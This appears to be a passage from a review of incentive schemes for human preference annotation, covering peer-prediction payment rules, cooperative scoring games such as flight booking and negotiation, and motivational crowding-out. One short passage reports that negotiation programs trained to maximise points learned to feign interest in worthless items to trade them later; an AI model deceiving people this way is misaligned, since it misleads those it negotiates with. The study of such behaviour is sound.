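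The rule depends on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if more than half of people would choose A over B, and more than half would choose B over C, then the share who would choose A over C must be larger than either share. The Bradley-Terry model has this property because the gap between the scores of A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The model also assumes that annotators have no reason to favour either reply before reading them, and that annotators differ only by chance.

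Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that anyone who alone departs from it lowers their own expected pay. They also prove that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more, and that the only one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they prefer. If everyone guesses, or always gives the same answer, the expected pay is zero.

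To see how much honesty is worth, suppose the three replies have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, but nobody knows which reply has which. Careful people choose the better of two replies 73 percent of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 88 percent of the time when they differ by 2. If both peers are honest, then averaged over the six possible orders, someone who prefers A to B should expect a 58 percent chance that the bonus peer chose C over B and a 42 percent chance that the penalty peer chose C over A. The expected pay is then as follows.

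| Annotator's report | Chance of +2 | Chance of 0 | Chance of −2 | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 29% | 58% | 13% | +0.33 |
| Reversed | 13% | 58% | 29% | −0.33 |
| Coin flip | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0 |

An annotator with commitment level η earns 0.33 × η on average when the peers are careful. Otherwise, the average pay is also multiplied by the peers' commitment level, so effort earns half as much when the peers read only half the items. If all the peers are guessing, an annotator has no reason to start reading.

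The pay is also very noisy. With one pair of peers per comparison, a buyer would need about 7,000 comparisons to tell an annotator with η = 0.95 from one with η = 0.80, at the same error rates as before. About 100 golden questions would be enough to do the same. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the pay over many pairs of peers, which reduces the noise and adds no cost if the labels already exist.

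Negative pay is impractical, but the buyer can add 2 to every payment without changing anyone's incentives. A coin-flipper then earns 2 per comparison and an honest annotator earns 2.33, so guessing earns 86 percent as much as honest work. Under the previous section's linear contract with self-checks, guessing earned 54 percent as much as careful work.

Chen and colleagues also calculated what real people would have earned, using a Japanese dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's ranking as honest and averaged the payment over 100 random draws of items and peers. The average across people was 0.14, and 78.5 percent of people averaged a positive payment. When coin flips replaced the reports, only about half did. The researchers also selected a subgroup of 249 people with similar backgrounds to fit the model better. In this subgroup, every set of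 three sushi satisfied ordinary transitivity, but only 69 percent satisfied the strong form. Honest reports still earned more, so the rule seems to work despite some violations.

### Paying for whole rankings

Many projects collect rankings instead of single comparisons, as InstructGPT did with its four to nine replies. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to plain agreement for this case. For each pair of replies, its rule adds a point if two annotators rank them in the same order and subtracts one if they don't. Two identical rankings of four replies score 6, since there are six pairs. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers the score to 4, and reversing the whole ranking lowers it to −6.

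Paying for plain agreement failed for "harmful" and "harmless" because those labels weren't equally common, so someone who noticed harm still expected most people to miss it. It works here if an annotator has no reason in advance to expect A to beat B. Preferring A then makes it more likely than not that another person prefers A too, so the honest answer is the one most likely to match.

Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for models in which there is one true order, and an annotator is more likely to see any two replies in that order than with their places swapped. The bonus-penalty proof treats annotators as equally reliable, but in these models some can be more accurate than others. Annotators can also know much more than they report, such as exactly how good they think each reply is.

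The proof shows that if everyone else is honest, honest reporting gives an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other report. This is stronger than a guarantee about average pay, and it matters to annotators who dislike risk or need a minimum score to be hired again. The result also holds for partial rankings, such as a top three or a sorting into tiers.

Everyone could still earn the maximum by submitting the same fixed ranking, such as the order in which the replies appear on screen. Chen and colleagues (2026) prevent this by shuffling the replies separately for each annotator. Among strategies that don't depend on the order or labelling of the replies, everyone ranking honestly then pays the most, tied only with everyone reversing their honest ranking. These guarantees require the buyer to pay at least two people to judge every pair that counts towards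 the score.

In simulations with 25 annotators ranking 30 items, honest reports earned more than random ones at all scores. As the number of items grew, pay also responded more clearly to an annotator's accuracy than under any rival rule tested, including a version of the bonus-penalty mechanism. On the sushi data, honesty did not have an advantage at every score, but average pay fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking more.

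### When everyone takes the same shortcut

The bonus-penalty theorem covers only strategies based on which reply a person prefers. But annotators can also see which reply is longer, and length ranks replies with perfect consistency. If everyone chooses the longer reply, and A is longer than B, then C has a two-thirds chance of being longer than B and only a one-third chance of being longer than A. Annotators can then expect to earn 0.67 without reading the replies, twice what honest annotators earn in the example above.

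If length is unrelated to quality, an annotator who chooses the longer reply earns nothing on average when the peers are honest. Once about a third of the peers choose by length, doing the same pays more than answering honestly. The share needed is smaller if annotators also count the effort they save.

Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of people who rank reviews of scientific papers by the authors' institutions instead of by quality. Shuffling the replies doesn't stop annotators from agreeing by choosing the longer one. Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing the replies for each annotator, but then annotators are no longer judging quite the same text. Annotators could also rely on a chatbot's opinion, and if they all paste the replies into the same model, they will agree almost perfectly.

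Random matching protects against small groups of colluders, who will seldom be paired, but not against a shortcut that many people find on their own. Chen and colleagues (2024) don't rule out better-paid equilibria in which annotators use different strategies. They think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally, but the length shortcut requires hardly any coordination.

A few golden questions in which the shorter reply is clearly better would expose annotators who agree by always choosing the longer one. They would also expose annotators who all reverse every answer, which no rule based only on agreement can penalise without some prior knowledge of how the labels should be distributed.

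### People with unusual tastes

The 2024 and 2026 models both treat disagreement as random variation around a common ranking. Annotators who disagree with most people on one pair aren't disadvantaged under these models, because they can't know they are in the minority and their own preference is still their best evidence of what others prefer. Annotators whose tastes differ systematically from the majority's are worse off.

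Suppose that 20 percent of annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to everyone else. In the bonus-penalty example, an honest member of the majority earns 0.20 per comparison and an honest member of the minority loses 0.20. A member of the minority could instead earn 0.20 by reporting the opposite of what they prefer. They may not realise this at first, but they will gradually learn it from their pay. If minority annotators start misreporting or quit, their preferences disappear from the data, and the buyer sees only that agreement has improved.

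Chen and colleagues (2024) think it is reasonable to assume that people have similar tastes when judging the quality of language-model replies, but not when giving political opinions. Their example of a divided group is phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something stable and cheap. In the sushi data, about one person in five would have earned less than zero for an honest ranking. By a rough calculation, chance alone would put about 15 percent of people below zero, so unusual taste probably explains only some of these cases.

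A buyer who knows which annotators are alike could compare each one with similar annotators. A version of the bonus-penalty rule for social networks pays for agreeing with a friend and deducts for agreeing with someone who isn't one. Using data from the music site Last.fm, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated that users who honestly reported whether they listened to Lady Gaga would have earned 0.37 on average, and 76 percent of them would have had a net gain. For the Beatles, the average was only 0.14. Crowdwork sites don't usually know who an annotator's friends are, and friends are the most able to coordinate their answers.

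Prelec's method deals with minorities most directly, because it rewards answers that are more common than annotators predicted, even if few people give them. But it requires annotators to predict other people's answers, which may be hard for someone who has never met people with the opposite taste.

### From theorems to paid annotators

The sushi eaters and Last.fm users weren't working under these payment rules. The researchers calculated afterwards what those people would have earned, so the results show that the rules would have rewarded honesty, but not that the prospect of pay would have made anyone honest or careful. Players of the ESP Game did respond to its rule, but they played for points and fun.

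Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues that used real money. Workers on Mechanical Turk received a private signal and reported it for either peer-prediction payments or a flat fee. Workers who received the flat fee reported truthfully more often than those who received peer-prediction payments.

This is evidence against assuming that people will find the honest equilibrium by themselves. It is less informative about preference labelling, because reporting a signal took hardly any effort, whereas the main reason to pay annotators by results is to get them to read. The researchers also told the workers only what each combination of reports would pay, but as Kong and colleagues note, a real survey organiser would have good reason to encourage honesty as well.

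Explaining the bonus-penalty rule would be harder still. An annotator would have to understand why choosing A over B earns money when one stranger prefers a third reply to B, and loses money when another stranger prefers that third reply to A. The buyer could instead promise that honest answers earn the most on average, but annotators may not believe this after their first few payments, because in the example above 13 percent of honest answers bring a penalty and 58 percent bring nothing. The ranking rule is much easier to explain, since it pays annotators for putting replies in the same order as someone else. But that explanation may lead them to think about what other people will say instead of which reply they prefer.

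## Giving both players a shared score

A joint game gives annotators a reason to make one particular partner understand them, whereas payment for agreement can make them think about what a stranger would choose. One player knows what they want, the other has to act on it, and both earn points if the result is good. Both lose money if the partner misreads a message, so the players use language for a purpose and the researcher can measure how well it worked.

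Players of the ESP Game also shared points, but only for typing the same word. In the games below, the points depend on whether a flight or an itinerary suits the person it is for. Players with unusual tastes are not at a disadvantage, because the score compares the result with their own preferences, not the majority's. The main weakness is that a player who writes careful messages earns nothing for them if the partner ignores them.

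### Booking flights for a stranger

FLIGHTPREF, the flight-booking game from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, paired workers from Mechanical Turk at random. One played a customer and the other played the customer's new personal assistant. The customer received eight preferences that the assistant couldn't see, covering features such as airline, price and number of stops. Each preference was a number: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The value of a flight to the customer was

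θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₈φ₈

where each φ describes one feature of the flight and each θ is the customer's preference for that feature. A customer with −1 for price and 0.5 for JetBlue likes JetBlue, but will give it up for a big enough saving.

In the first round, both players saw the same three flights and the customer wrote a message describing the one they wanted. Each of the next five rounds had three new flights. The assistant could book one straight away or ask the customer for another message. After a wrong booking, the customer had to write a message describing the right flight. Each pair played six games of six rounds, with new preferences in each game.

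Workers earned $4 for 30 minutes, plus 20 cents for every 25 points. Both players gained or lost points according to what the assistant did:

- Booking the right flight earned 25 points, worth 20 cents.
- Booking a wrong flight cost 100 points, or 80 cents.
- Asking for help cost 20 points, or 16 cents.

The bonus could be larger than the base pay. A pair who booked correctly in all 36 rounds and never asked for help would have earned $7.20 each, or $6.00 if the opening rounds didn't count.

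These points make random clicking a bad strategy, because an assistant who picks one of the three flights at random loses 58 points on average. By contrast, under both the linear contract with self-checks and the bonus-penalty mechanism, a worker who flipped a coin earned more than half as much as a careful one. A pair who guessed throughout FLIGHTPREF would presumably still have received their $4, but would have earned no bonus.

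### When to guess and when to ask

The paper doesn't give a figure for how sure an assistant should be before booking without help, but the points imply one. If the assistant has probability q of being right, booking earns an average of 25q − 100(1 − q) = 125q − 100 points.

The value of asking depends on whether an assistant who asks can still earn points in the same round, which the published rules leave open. If the assistant loses 20 points by asking and can't earn any more that round, booking is better when q is above 64 percent. If the new message leads to a guaranteed 25 points, asking earns 5 points overall, and booking is better only when q is above 84 percent. A wrong booking also brings a new message, and if the assistant could then book again for a guaranteed 25 points, the threshold would be 80 percent. All three thresholds are higher in the early rounds, because a new message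 also helps with later bookings.

These thresholds are demanding. The researchers calculated how often someone would pick the best flight if they knew some of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the others. They would pick it 43 percent of the time if they knew one preference and 65 percent of the time if they knew four. An assistant who had learned half of the customer's preferences would therefore only just reach the lowest threshold on an average set of flights. Some sets are easier, such as those where two of the three flights are with an airline the customer hates, so a good assistant would book on the easy sets and ask on the hard ones.

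The 813 games contain 2,568 messages, or just over three per game. The first message was required, so on average assistants asked for help or booked the wrong flight in about two of the five later rounds.

The customer also has a reason to plan for later rounds. Suppose that asking always leads to a correct booking. If the customer's first message only identifies the first flight, the assistant has to ask in each of the five later rounds, which then earn 5 points each instead of 25. A first message with enough information for all five would earn an extra 100 points, or 80 cents. That is six minutes' wages at the base rate, so it is worth spending some time on the message.

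### Messages for now and messages for later

The model in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* assumes that customers do have both aims. It gives the probability that a customer with preferences θ, looking at a particular set of flights, will write a particular message:

P(message) = α × P_action(message) + (1 − α) × P_reward(message)

P_action describes a customer who only wants the assistant to book the right flight now, while P_reward describes one who only wants to explain their likes and dislikes. The number α sets the balance between the two, and the researchers fixed it at 0.5.

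The program then considers many possible sets of preferences and gives more weight to those that would have made the customer's message likely. Suppose the customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive of the three. Because the customer mentioned the airline and not the price, a liking for JetBlue is a better explanation than a liking for expensive flights, which the choice alone might suggest. The customer may still prefer cheap flights when other things are equal.

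To test the program, the researchers generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often its estimated preferences picked out the customer's best flight. Random guessing would get 33.3 percent right.

| How the program reads a message | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only as a request for one flight | 52.8% |
| Only as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| As a mixture of both | 59.1% |

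The mixture's lead over the description-only version is small but statistically significant. Messages varied a lot, from "i like the flight that is $64" to long accounts of which airlines the customer would never fly with. The program would have reached 62.9 percent if it had used the better of the two single readings in each round.

A related experiment shows that the number of later decisions strongly affects the kind of advice people give. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people on Prolific to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. Participants used menus to choose either an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how good or bad spotted mushrooms are. Some tourists were visiting only the patch the participant could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches. The 99 people who passed the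 attention and comprehension checks mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to tourists visiting more.

In the theory behind the experiment, the value of a message to a speaker whose listener will make H choices is

(1/H) × benefit now + (1 − 1/H) × average benefit later

At the start of a FLIGHTPREF game, H is 6, so later choices carry five-sixths of the weight. In the last round, H is 1, and the customer has no reason to describe anything except the current flight. The scoring should therefore produce more descriptions early in the game and more bare instructions towards the end, although a fixed α of 0.5 can't represent that change. A researcher who wanted descriptions throughout could end each game at a random point, so that players wouldn't know which round was the last.

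The mushroom experiment also tested whether guides would exaggerate when doing so helps the tourist, for instance by rating spotted mushrooms at +2 when they are really worth +1. Participants regularly chose the true statement even when the exaggeration would have helped more. This is encouraging, but they never saw how the tourists did, so unlike players who see points after every round, they had no chance to learn that exaggerating works.

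The accuracy figures for FLIGHTPREF are now of historical interest because the programs used BERT, an early and small language model. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later flight task with four features, in which the assistant learns from the customer's choices instead of messages. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on this later task, a specially trained model with 9 billion parameters gave the same recommendation as an ideal statistical reasoner 84 percent of the time. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, and neither result comes from a leading model of 2026.

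### Keeping the best games

The researchers tested their programs on the 91 highest-scoring games, about one in nine, because the players had communicated most effectively in those games. They trained the programs on the remaining games.

Selecting by score is an easy way to remove pairs who weren't trying, but a pair can also score highly because the customer wrote clearly, the assistant guessed luckily, or the hidden preferences were easy to explain, as when a customer strongly likes one airline and cares about little else. Each request for help deducted 20 points, so the selection favours games with few messages and probably under-represents customers who simply named a flight each time the assistant asked. The programs' accuracy figures are probably higher than they would be with average players.

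A shared score measures how well the pair performed together, not how well each player did. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) found that training that had improved an AI's results with another program did not significantly improve its results with human partners. A researcher who removes low-scoring games will also remove some good messages that the partner failed to use. If each person plays with several partners, the researcher can estimate how much each person contributes.

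### Why the researchers assign the preferences

FLIGHTPREF's instructions called the assigned preferences "fake" and asked players to pretend the preferences were real. Because the computer drew each of the eight numbers at random from five values, about 40 percent of customers had to like a higher price, and 20 percent had to be indifferent to it. One customer wrote that "paying more is important", which few travellers would say. The researchers suggest that later projects could study people's real preferences, or at least use more natural ones.

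Real preferences would make the score much harder to trust, because both players would gain if the customer called every booking correct. Having the customer record a choice before the assistant books would prevent this, but the customer could still raise the score by always choosing the cheapest flight, since that preference is easy to explain. With assigned preferences, players can't raise their score by changing what they want.

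Assigned preferences allow another shortcut, in which the customer types them all out. They consist of eight numbers with five possible values each, and would give the assistant everything needed for the rest of the game. The assistant would still have to do some arithmetic in each round, but no other message could be worth more points. The published rules don't mention any measure to prevent this.

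Published examples suggest that some customers listed some of their preferences as if reading from a list of settings. One explained that "price and number of stops are a bad factor for me also". Even customers who tried to describe everything left the trade-offs unclear, such as how much extra they would pay to avoid a stop. Customers also tended to mention their most extreme preferences and to repeat them in later rounds. Weaker preferences may therefore hardly appear in what customers said, and a program has to infer them from the choice of flights.

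### Three larger decisions

*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* extends the shared score to longer conversations and does more to prevent shortcuts. Its formal goal is to choose a decision and a series of messages that maximise

value of the decision − total cost of the messages

The cost stands for the time and effort of communicating. It makes players work out what their partner already knows and which facts could change the decision, since the best strategy would otherwise be to tell their partner everything.

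The researchers built three games around this idea.

In Assignment, two players act as conference organisers and match eight reviewers to eight papers. A table gives a score for each of the 64 possible pairings, and each player has a 40 percent chance of seeing any given score. On average, a player sees about 26 scores, and the partner also sees about 10 of them. The computer keeps only games in which pooling the two players' information would raise the achievable total by at least 25 percent over what either could achieve alone, so players always have a good reason to talk.

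In Planning, a traveller and an assistant choose three places to visit in a city. The traveller has ten preferences, including a budget and a dislike of long journeys. The assistant can search a database of restaurants, museums, parks and other sites, but doesn't know what the traveller wants.

In Mediation, an assistant books flights for two friends who want to arrive at about the same time. The assistant chats with each of them separately. Each friend knows which of their own meetings are important, while the assistant sees the flight options and the work calendars.

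The researchers collected 409 conversations from Mechanical Turk workers and people they hired directly. Pairs played for the tiered bonus of up to $2.00 and reached about 90 percent of the maximum score in Assignment and Planning, and almost 100 percent in Mediation. The median conversation took 8 minutes and 19 seconds. In 2023, the researchers also tried the language model GPT-3 as an assistant. It did worse than human assistants and needed longer conversations, but it is now several generations out of date.

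The bonus didn't match the formal goal exactly, because it rewarded the quality of the proposal but deducted nothing for messages. Players lost only their own time by having a long conversation. Workers who wanted the top bonus therefore had a reason to share as much as possible, though those in a hurry would keep the conversation short.

Charging for messages would also have side effects. FLIGHTPREF charges for each request, which encourages customers to put as much as possible into one message. A charge for every word would encourage terse messages. Either effect might be acceptable if real users have similar reasons to limit their messages or words, but a researcher who wants natural language shouldn't set a charge that discourages writing much more than the effort of typing discourages an ordinary user.

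### Making shortcuts harder

In Assignment, an obvious shortcut would be for players to exchange numeric scores, which real organisers wouldn't normally have. To discourage this, the computer multiplies all the scores each player sees by a different secret constant between 1 and 10. A reviewer whose true score is 80 might appear as 160 to one player and 400 to the other. Players can still say that Alice is a much better choice than Bob for a paper, as real organisers might, but their raw numbers aren't directly comparable.

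A determined pair could work around this. If both can see the score for Alice on paper 8, they can compare their two numbers once and use the ratio, 2.5 in the example above, to convert every other score. They could also describe each score as a fraction of the highest one on their own screen. The true scores run from 0 to 100, and the highest of 26 random scores will usually be above 90, so these fractions would be nearly comparable.

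Similarly, in one published conversation, a player says they see only "4/10 levels of confidence" for two of the reviewers, and the partner later replies that the remaining options are "all red", presumably the colour of the cells on the screen. Rescaling made trading numbers less convenient, but these players had invented their own rating scale.

Some pairs also recited everything they could see and decided at the end. The researchers describe this as a common strategy in Assignment, though not the most common one, and say it led to exceptionally long conversations. It was most practical there because each player had so little information. Conversations in Assignment averaged 18 messages, compared with 9 in Planning and 11 in Mediation. In Planning and Mediation, players more often asked questions or tried to find out what their partner could see.

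Dialogues in which players recite their lists are less useful for training an assistant, because they contain few examples of someone working out which question to ask. Reciting can still be natural, since two colleagues with short lists might well read them out to each other.

Planning describes each preference to travellers in words, to prevent players from exchanging numbers. Each description comes with a strength of strong negative, mild negative, mild positive or strong positive. The computer leaves out preferences that would seem strange, such as wanting a restaurant without takeaway food, so players don't have to pretend to want them. In one published conversation, the traveller asks for live music on a budget of less than $40 and then for a park to take the children to, as a real tourist might.

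However, the traveller in Planning also sees a score for every proposal, with the points for each place, the travel time and the budget listed separately. The researchers included this because real people can usually tell how they feel about a plan even if they couldn't have listed their preferences beforehand. A traveller could also pass these numbers on, for example by saying that the museum was worth more points than the park, or that the journey lost too many. The researchers don't report that anyone did this, but the design allows it.

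The researchers ran several rounds of collection and invited back the players they judged cooperative. This probably removed people who weren't trying, but it also gave everyone else a reason to seem agreeable. The conversations may therefore not represent real users who are impatient or vague, or who change their minds.

### When the score gives away the answer

Points can encourage players only if they know about them, but showing the score can make messages between players less necessary. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes a teaching game that had this problem. Each of 104 pairs played ten levels, in which a learner had 8 seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth. After every level, the teacher could send the learner as many chat messages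 as they liked. Both players received $1.50 and a bonus of up to $1.00 that depended on the learner's score.

During the chat, both players could also see the score and the bonus they had earned so far. For example, a learner who had collected only three pink squares and saw a score of 27 could work out that pink squares were worth about 9 points each without reading the teacher's messages. The researchers acknowledged that the display leaked information this way, but kept it because they had found it important for encouraging active participation. They give no results without the display, so it is hard to say how much it increased participation.

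The leak affected the comparison between people and programs. Human learners averaged 44.3 percent of the maximum score, and the best of three programs averaged 42.8 percent when it learned from live teachers. The programs could not see the score, so the people had an advantage unrelated to understanding language. The programs are too old for the result to apply to current models, but a similar leak would distort a comparison made today.

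The display may have changed the teachers' messages too. About 63 percent of levels included praise or criticism, such as "Keep it up excellent", 34 percent included a description of which shapes were good or bad, and 6 percent included an instruction about where the learner should have gone. Praise gave human learners little information beyond their score. Teachers may have meant it mainly as encouragement, or may have thought the score made further explanation unnecessary. They used more descriptions at first and switched to praise as the learners improved. Human teaching often follows this pattern, so the display may not be the cause.

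A simple alternative would be to show the running score only to the teacher, who already knows what the shapes are worth, and to show the learner the bonus at the end of the session. This would stop the leak but might make the learner less motivated. Sumers and colleagues' experience suggests that researchers should test for that before using this design on a large scale.

Sumers and colleagues kept the pairs who played badly. Some learners ignored their teachers, who became frustrated, and some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. Keeping these games lowers the average quality of the data, but it preserves examples of confusion and annoyance, which an assistant will see in real users.

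### Points that pull the players apart

Players can share a goal but have different reasons to help each other. *Recommendation as a Communication Game* (Kang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which a "seeker" is given five films they have supposedly enjoyed. An "expert" is given five other films, one of which is similar to the seeker's, and must work out which one to recommend. Workers on Mechanical Turk played 9,125 of these games and earned points that they could exchange for a bonus once they had enough.

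The seeker's five films came from the viewing history of a user of MovieLens, a film-rating site. These assigned preferences are more realistic than random numbers because at least one person had watched all five films. But the worker playing the seeker might never have seen them, and had only a Wikipedia paragraph about each. A statistical model of viewing habits determined which film was the correct recommendation, so a seeker could honestly reject it and still lose points.

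An expert could win by suggesting the films one after another without asking any questions. Kang and colleagues argued that this didn't happen, because experts made only 1.16 wrong recommendations per game on average, while someone naming the five films in random order would average two. Also, 37.6 percent of games ended at the first recommendation, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing. These figures show that most experts learned something from the conversation, but an average can't rule out that a minority of pairs used the shortcut.

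The points did little to discourage random play. An expert playing randomly would have earned 43.2 points on average, about 70 percent of the 61.3 that real players earned. For the seeker, the figure was 75 percent. Good conversation must have depended partly on something else, such as enjoyment of the game or the engagingness rating that players gave each other at the end.

The seeker's rewards also conflict with the shared goal. Seekers earn points both for accepting the correct film and for rejecting a wrong one, so a seeker who is vague may get more wrong recommendations and more chances to earn points by rejecting them. Kang and colleagues don't report that seekers were vague on purpose, and many wouldn't have thought of it. A fully shared score would remove this incentive.

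Negotiation makes the conflict of interest explicit. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of workers to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and tried to score as many points as possible. If the players reported different deals at the end, both scored zero. Workers earned 15 cents per conversation, plus 5 cents if they reached the maximum score. The researchers chose the values so that the two players could never both reach the maximum, so at most one could earn the bonus.

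In FLIGHTPREF, a customer who says they love JetBlue has every reason to tell the truth, but a player in a negotiation who says they want the hats may be planning to trade them for something more valuable. Lewis and colleagues found that programs trained to win points learned to do this by claiming interest in an item that was worth nothing to them. The human players were generally honest, according to Lewis and colleagues, but a reward model that treated negotiators' words as plain statements of preference would still sometimes learn the wrong values.

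The negotiations were also short, with an average of 6.6 turns of about eight words each. Eighty percent ended with both players reporting the same deal. The average score was 6 out of 10, and a player who scored 6 earned no more money than one who scored 3. Because most players had little money at stake, the pay may have encouraged them to settle quickly, although the instructions told them to try hard for points.

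In the table below, the third column lists distortions that researchers reported or that appear in their published data. The fourth lists distortions that the incentives make likely but that nobody has documented in these games.

| Scheme | Behaviour rewarded | Distortion observed | Distortion inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking (*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*) | Messages that help the assistant book correctly now and later | Customers repeat their strongest preferences; some messages sound like lists of settings | Dictating all eight numbers; bare instructions in the last round |
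| Joint decisions (*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*) | A proposal close to the best possible one | Some pairs recite everything they see; one pair uses an improvised rating scale | Passing on the points shown for a proposal; seeming agreeable to be invited back |
| Teaching game (Sumers and colleagues, 2020) | Feedback that raises the learner's score | The displayed score reveals what the shapes are worth | Learners rely on the score and read less; teachers explain less |
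| Film recommendation (Kang and colleagues) | Recommending the right film; accepting it or rejecting a wrong one | None reported; experts make fewer wrong suggestions than guessing would produce | A minority of experts name films one by one; seekers stay vague to earn points from rejections |
| Negotiation (Lewis and colleagues) | Getting the most valuable items for oneself | One pair in five fails to report a matching deal | Players hide or misstate what they want; most settle quickly because only a maximum score pays extra |

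## Relying on people's own reasons to take part

Bonuses for passing checks, payments for agreement and shared scores all rely on annotators taking more care when they gain something by it. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also titled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) that such rewards can do harm by weakening the interest that would have made people careful without them. They recommend collecting data from people who already have a reason to take part and using rewards only as gentle encouragement.

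### How pay could make data worse

Santy and colleagues define quality as naturalness. Data is natural if it shows how people behave in their ordinary activities, such as correcting a Wikipedia article or answering a question on Reddit. By this standard, an annotator who invents a question to fill a quota produces worse data than someone who asks because they want to know the answer.

Paid annotators may start out interested in the work as well as the money. According to Santy and colleagues, the money gradually displaces that interest, an effect known as crowding out. Annotators then put less thought into the work, and buyers respond by raising bonuses and tightening control. Buyers also split the work into small, repetitive tasks so that many people can do it at once, which leaves each annotator with little idea of what the work is for. Annotators who care only about the money look for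 the fastest way to earn it, such as having a chatbot do the task, and buyers tighten control again.

The paper is an argument from psychology and economics and has no new data. A simpler explanation for the shortcuts is that annotators save effort when nobody can see how hard they work. If so, a well-designed bonus should improve the data, whereas if the problem is lost interest, a bonus may help for a while and then make things worse. Santy and colleagues contrast Mechanical Turk with Wikipedia, but the two sites attract different people to do different work, so the contrast can't show which explanation is right.

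Naturalness is also a questionable standard for some preference data. Many people who ask a chatbot to explain inflation probably skim the reply. A developer who wants to know which explanation people like should collect those quick reactions, but finding out which one is correct requires someone to read both closely, even if hardly anyone would ordinarily do that.

### A prize for drawing

Lepper and colleagues published the main experiment behind the argument in 1973. As Santy and colleagues describe it, the participants were preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. One group drew for a promised reward, a second got a surprise reward, and a third got nothing. After the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one spent significantly less time drawing by choice than the others. Raters also judged their drawings slightly worse.

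Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, and Santy and colleagues give two explanations for it. Self-perception theory holds that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who drew for a prize may conclude that the prize was the reason. Self-determination theory holds that people need to feel they are acting freely, and a promised reward can make a pastime feel like an obligation.

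Unlike these children, someone who joins a crowdwork site to pay the rent may have had no interest for the reward to displace. The clearest result also concerns what happened after the rewards ended, but annotators' pay normally continues for as long as they work, and a buyer has little reason to care whether they would label for free. The difference in quality is more relevant to annotation, but it was slight.

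The experiment is a better guide to what might happen if a volunteer project began to pay, or if a chat application paid users for ratings they already gave for free. Some specialists who take annotation work because the questions interest them may also resemble the children. Self-determination theory applies more widely than the experiment, since people can resent tight control whatever their reason for taking the job.

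Santy and colleagues suggest recognising contributors after they have taken part, which fits the finding that surprise rewards did no harm. But a project could do this only a few times before contributors came to expect it.

### Playing a character for stars

Of the alternatives, Santy and colleagues explore games most fully, because a designer can set the rules and people will still play by choice. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* with LIGHT, a free role-playing game from Facebook's AI research group. A player and a language model each received a character and backstory in a fantasy world, then talked for six turns each. The player could then meet someone new, start again as another character or stop.

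The game collected ordinary dialogue, not comparisons between replies, so it is only a partial test of how to collect preference data. But it can be compared unusually directly with paid work, because crowdworkers had already written lines for the same fantasy world. The 1,052 crowdworkers wrote about 111,000 lines, and the game's 13,188 players wrote about 231,000.

Shuster and colleagues bought advertisements to attract players, and each player's line cost about a fifth as much as a crowdworker's. They then trained models to pick the real next line of a conversation from 20 candidates. Reaching 80.6 percent accuracy with crowdworkers' lines cost more than eight times as much as reaching it with players' lines. The players' costs include only advertising, not the work of building the game.

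The test for that comparison used players' conversations, which gave the players' data an advantage. The table shows how adding all the players' lines to the crowdworkers' lines affected the models' results on both kinds of conversation.

| Source of the test conversations | Trained on crowdworkers' lines only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 81.6% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers, familiar locations | 87.1% | 87.7% |
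| Crowdworkers, new locations | 82.4% | 83.5% |

Most of the improvement was in predicting players. Shuster and colleagues wanted this, since players would be the ones using the model. The result is good evidence for collecting data from a product's own users, but weaker evidence that unpaid people write better data in general.

The players' language also reflected their reasons for playing. They used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers did, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often, and they talked less about farms and harvests. Shuster and colleagues note that the crowdworkers were more willing to discuss dry subjects. A developer who needs conversations about tax or crop yields may therefore have to pay people to have them.

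Boredom affected players' choices in another way. Players were about 3 percentage points less likely to continue after talking to a larger model than after talking to a small one, although the larger model made fewer mistakes. Crowdworkers who tested versions of both models flagged more of the larger one's lines as repetitive or boring (5.3 percent against 2.1 percent), but gave the two almost identical overall ratings, possibly because they had agreed to finish the conversation, while players could leave. Players' decisions therefore provided information that the paid ratings did not, but a developer who followed those decisions alone would have chosen the model that made more mistakes.

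LIGHT did reward its players, though not with money. After each line, an automated "dungeon master" awarded stars, which counted towards badges and a public leaderboard. It ranked the player's line against lines from its training data according to how well each one fitted the conversation. A place in the top 100 earned four stars, the top 1,000 three and the top 2,000 two. (The paper elsewhere gives the maximum as five.)

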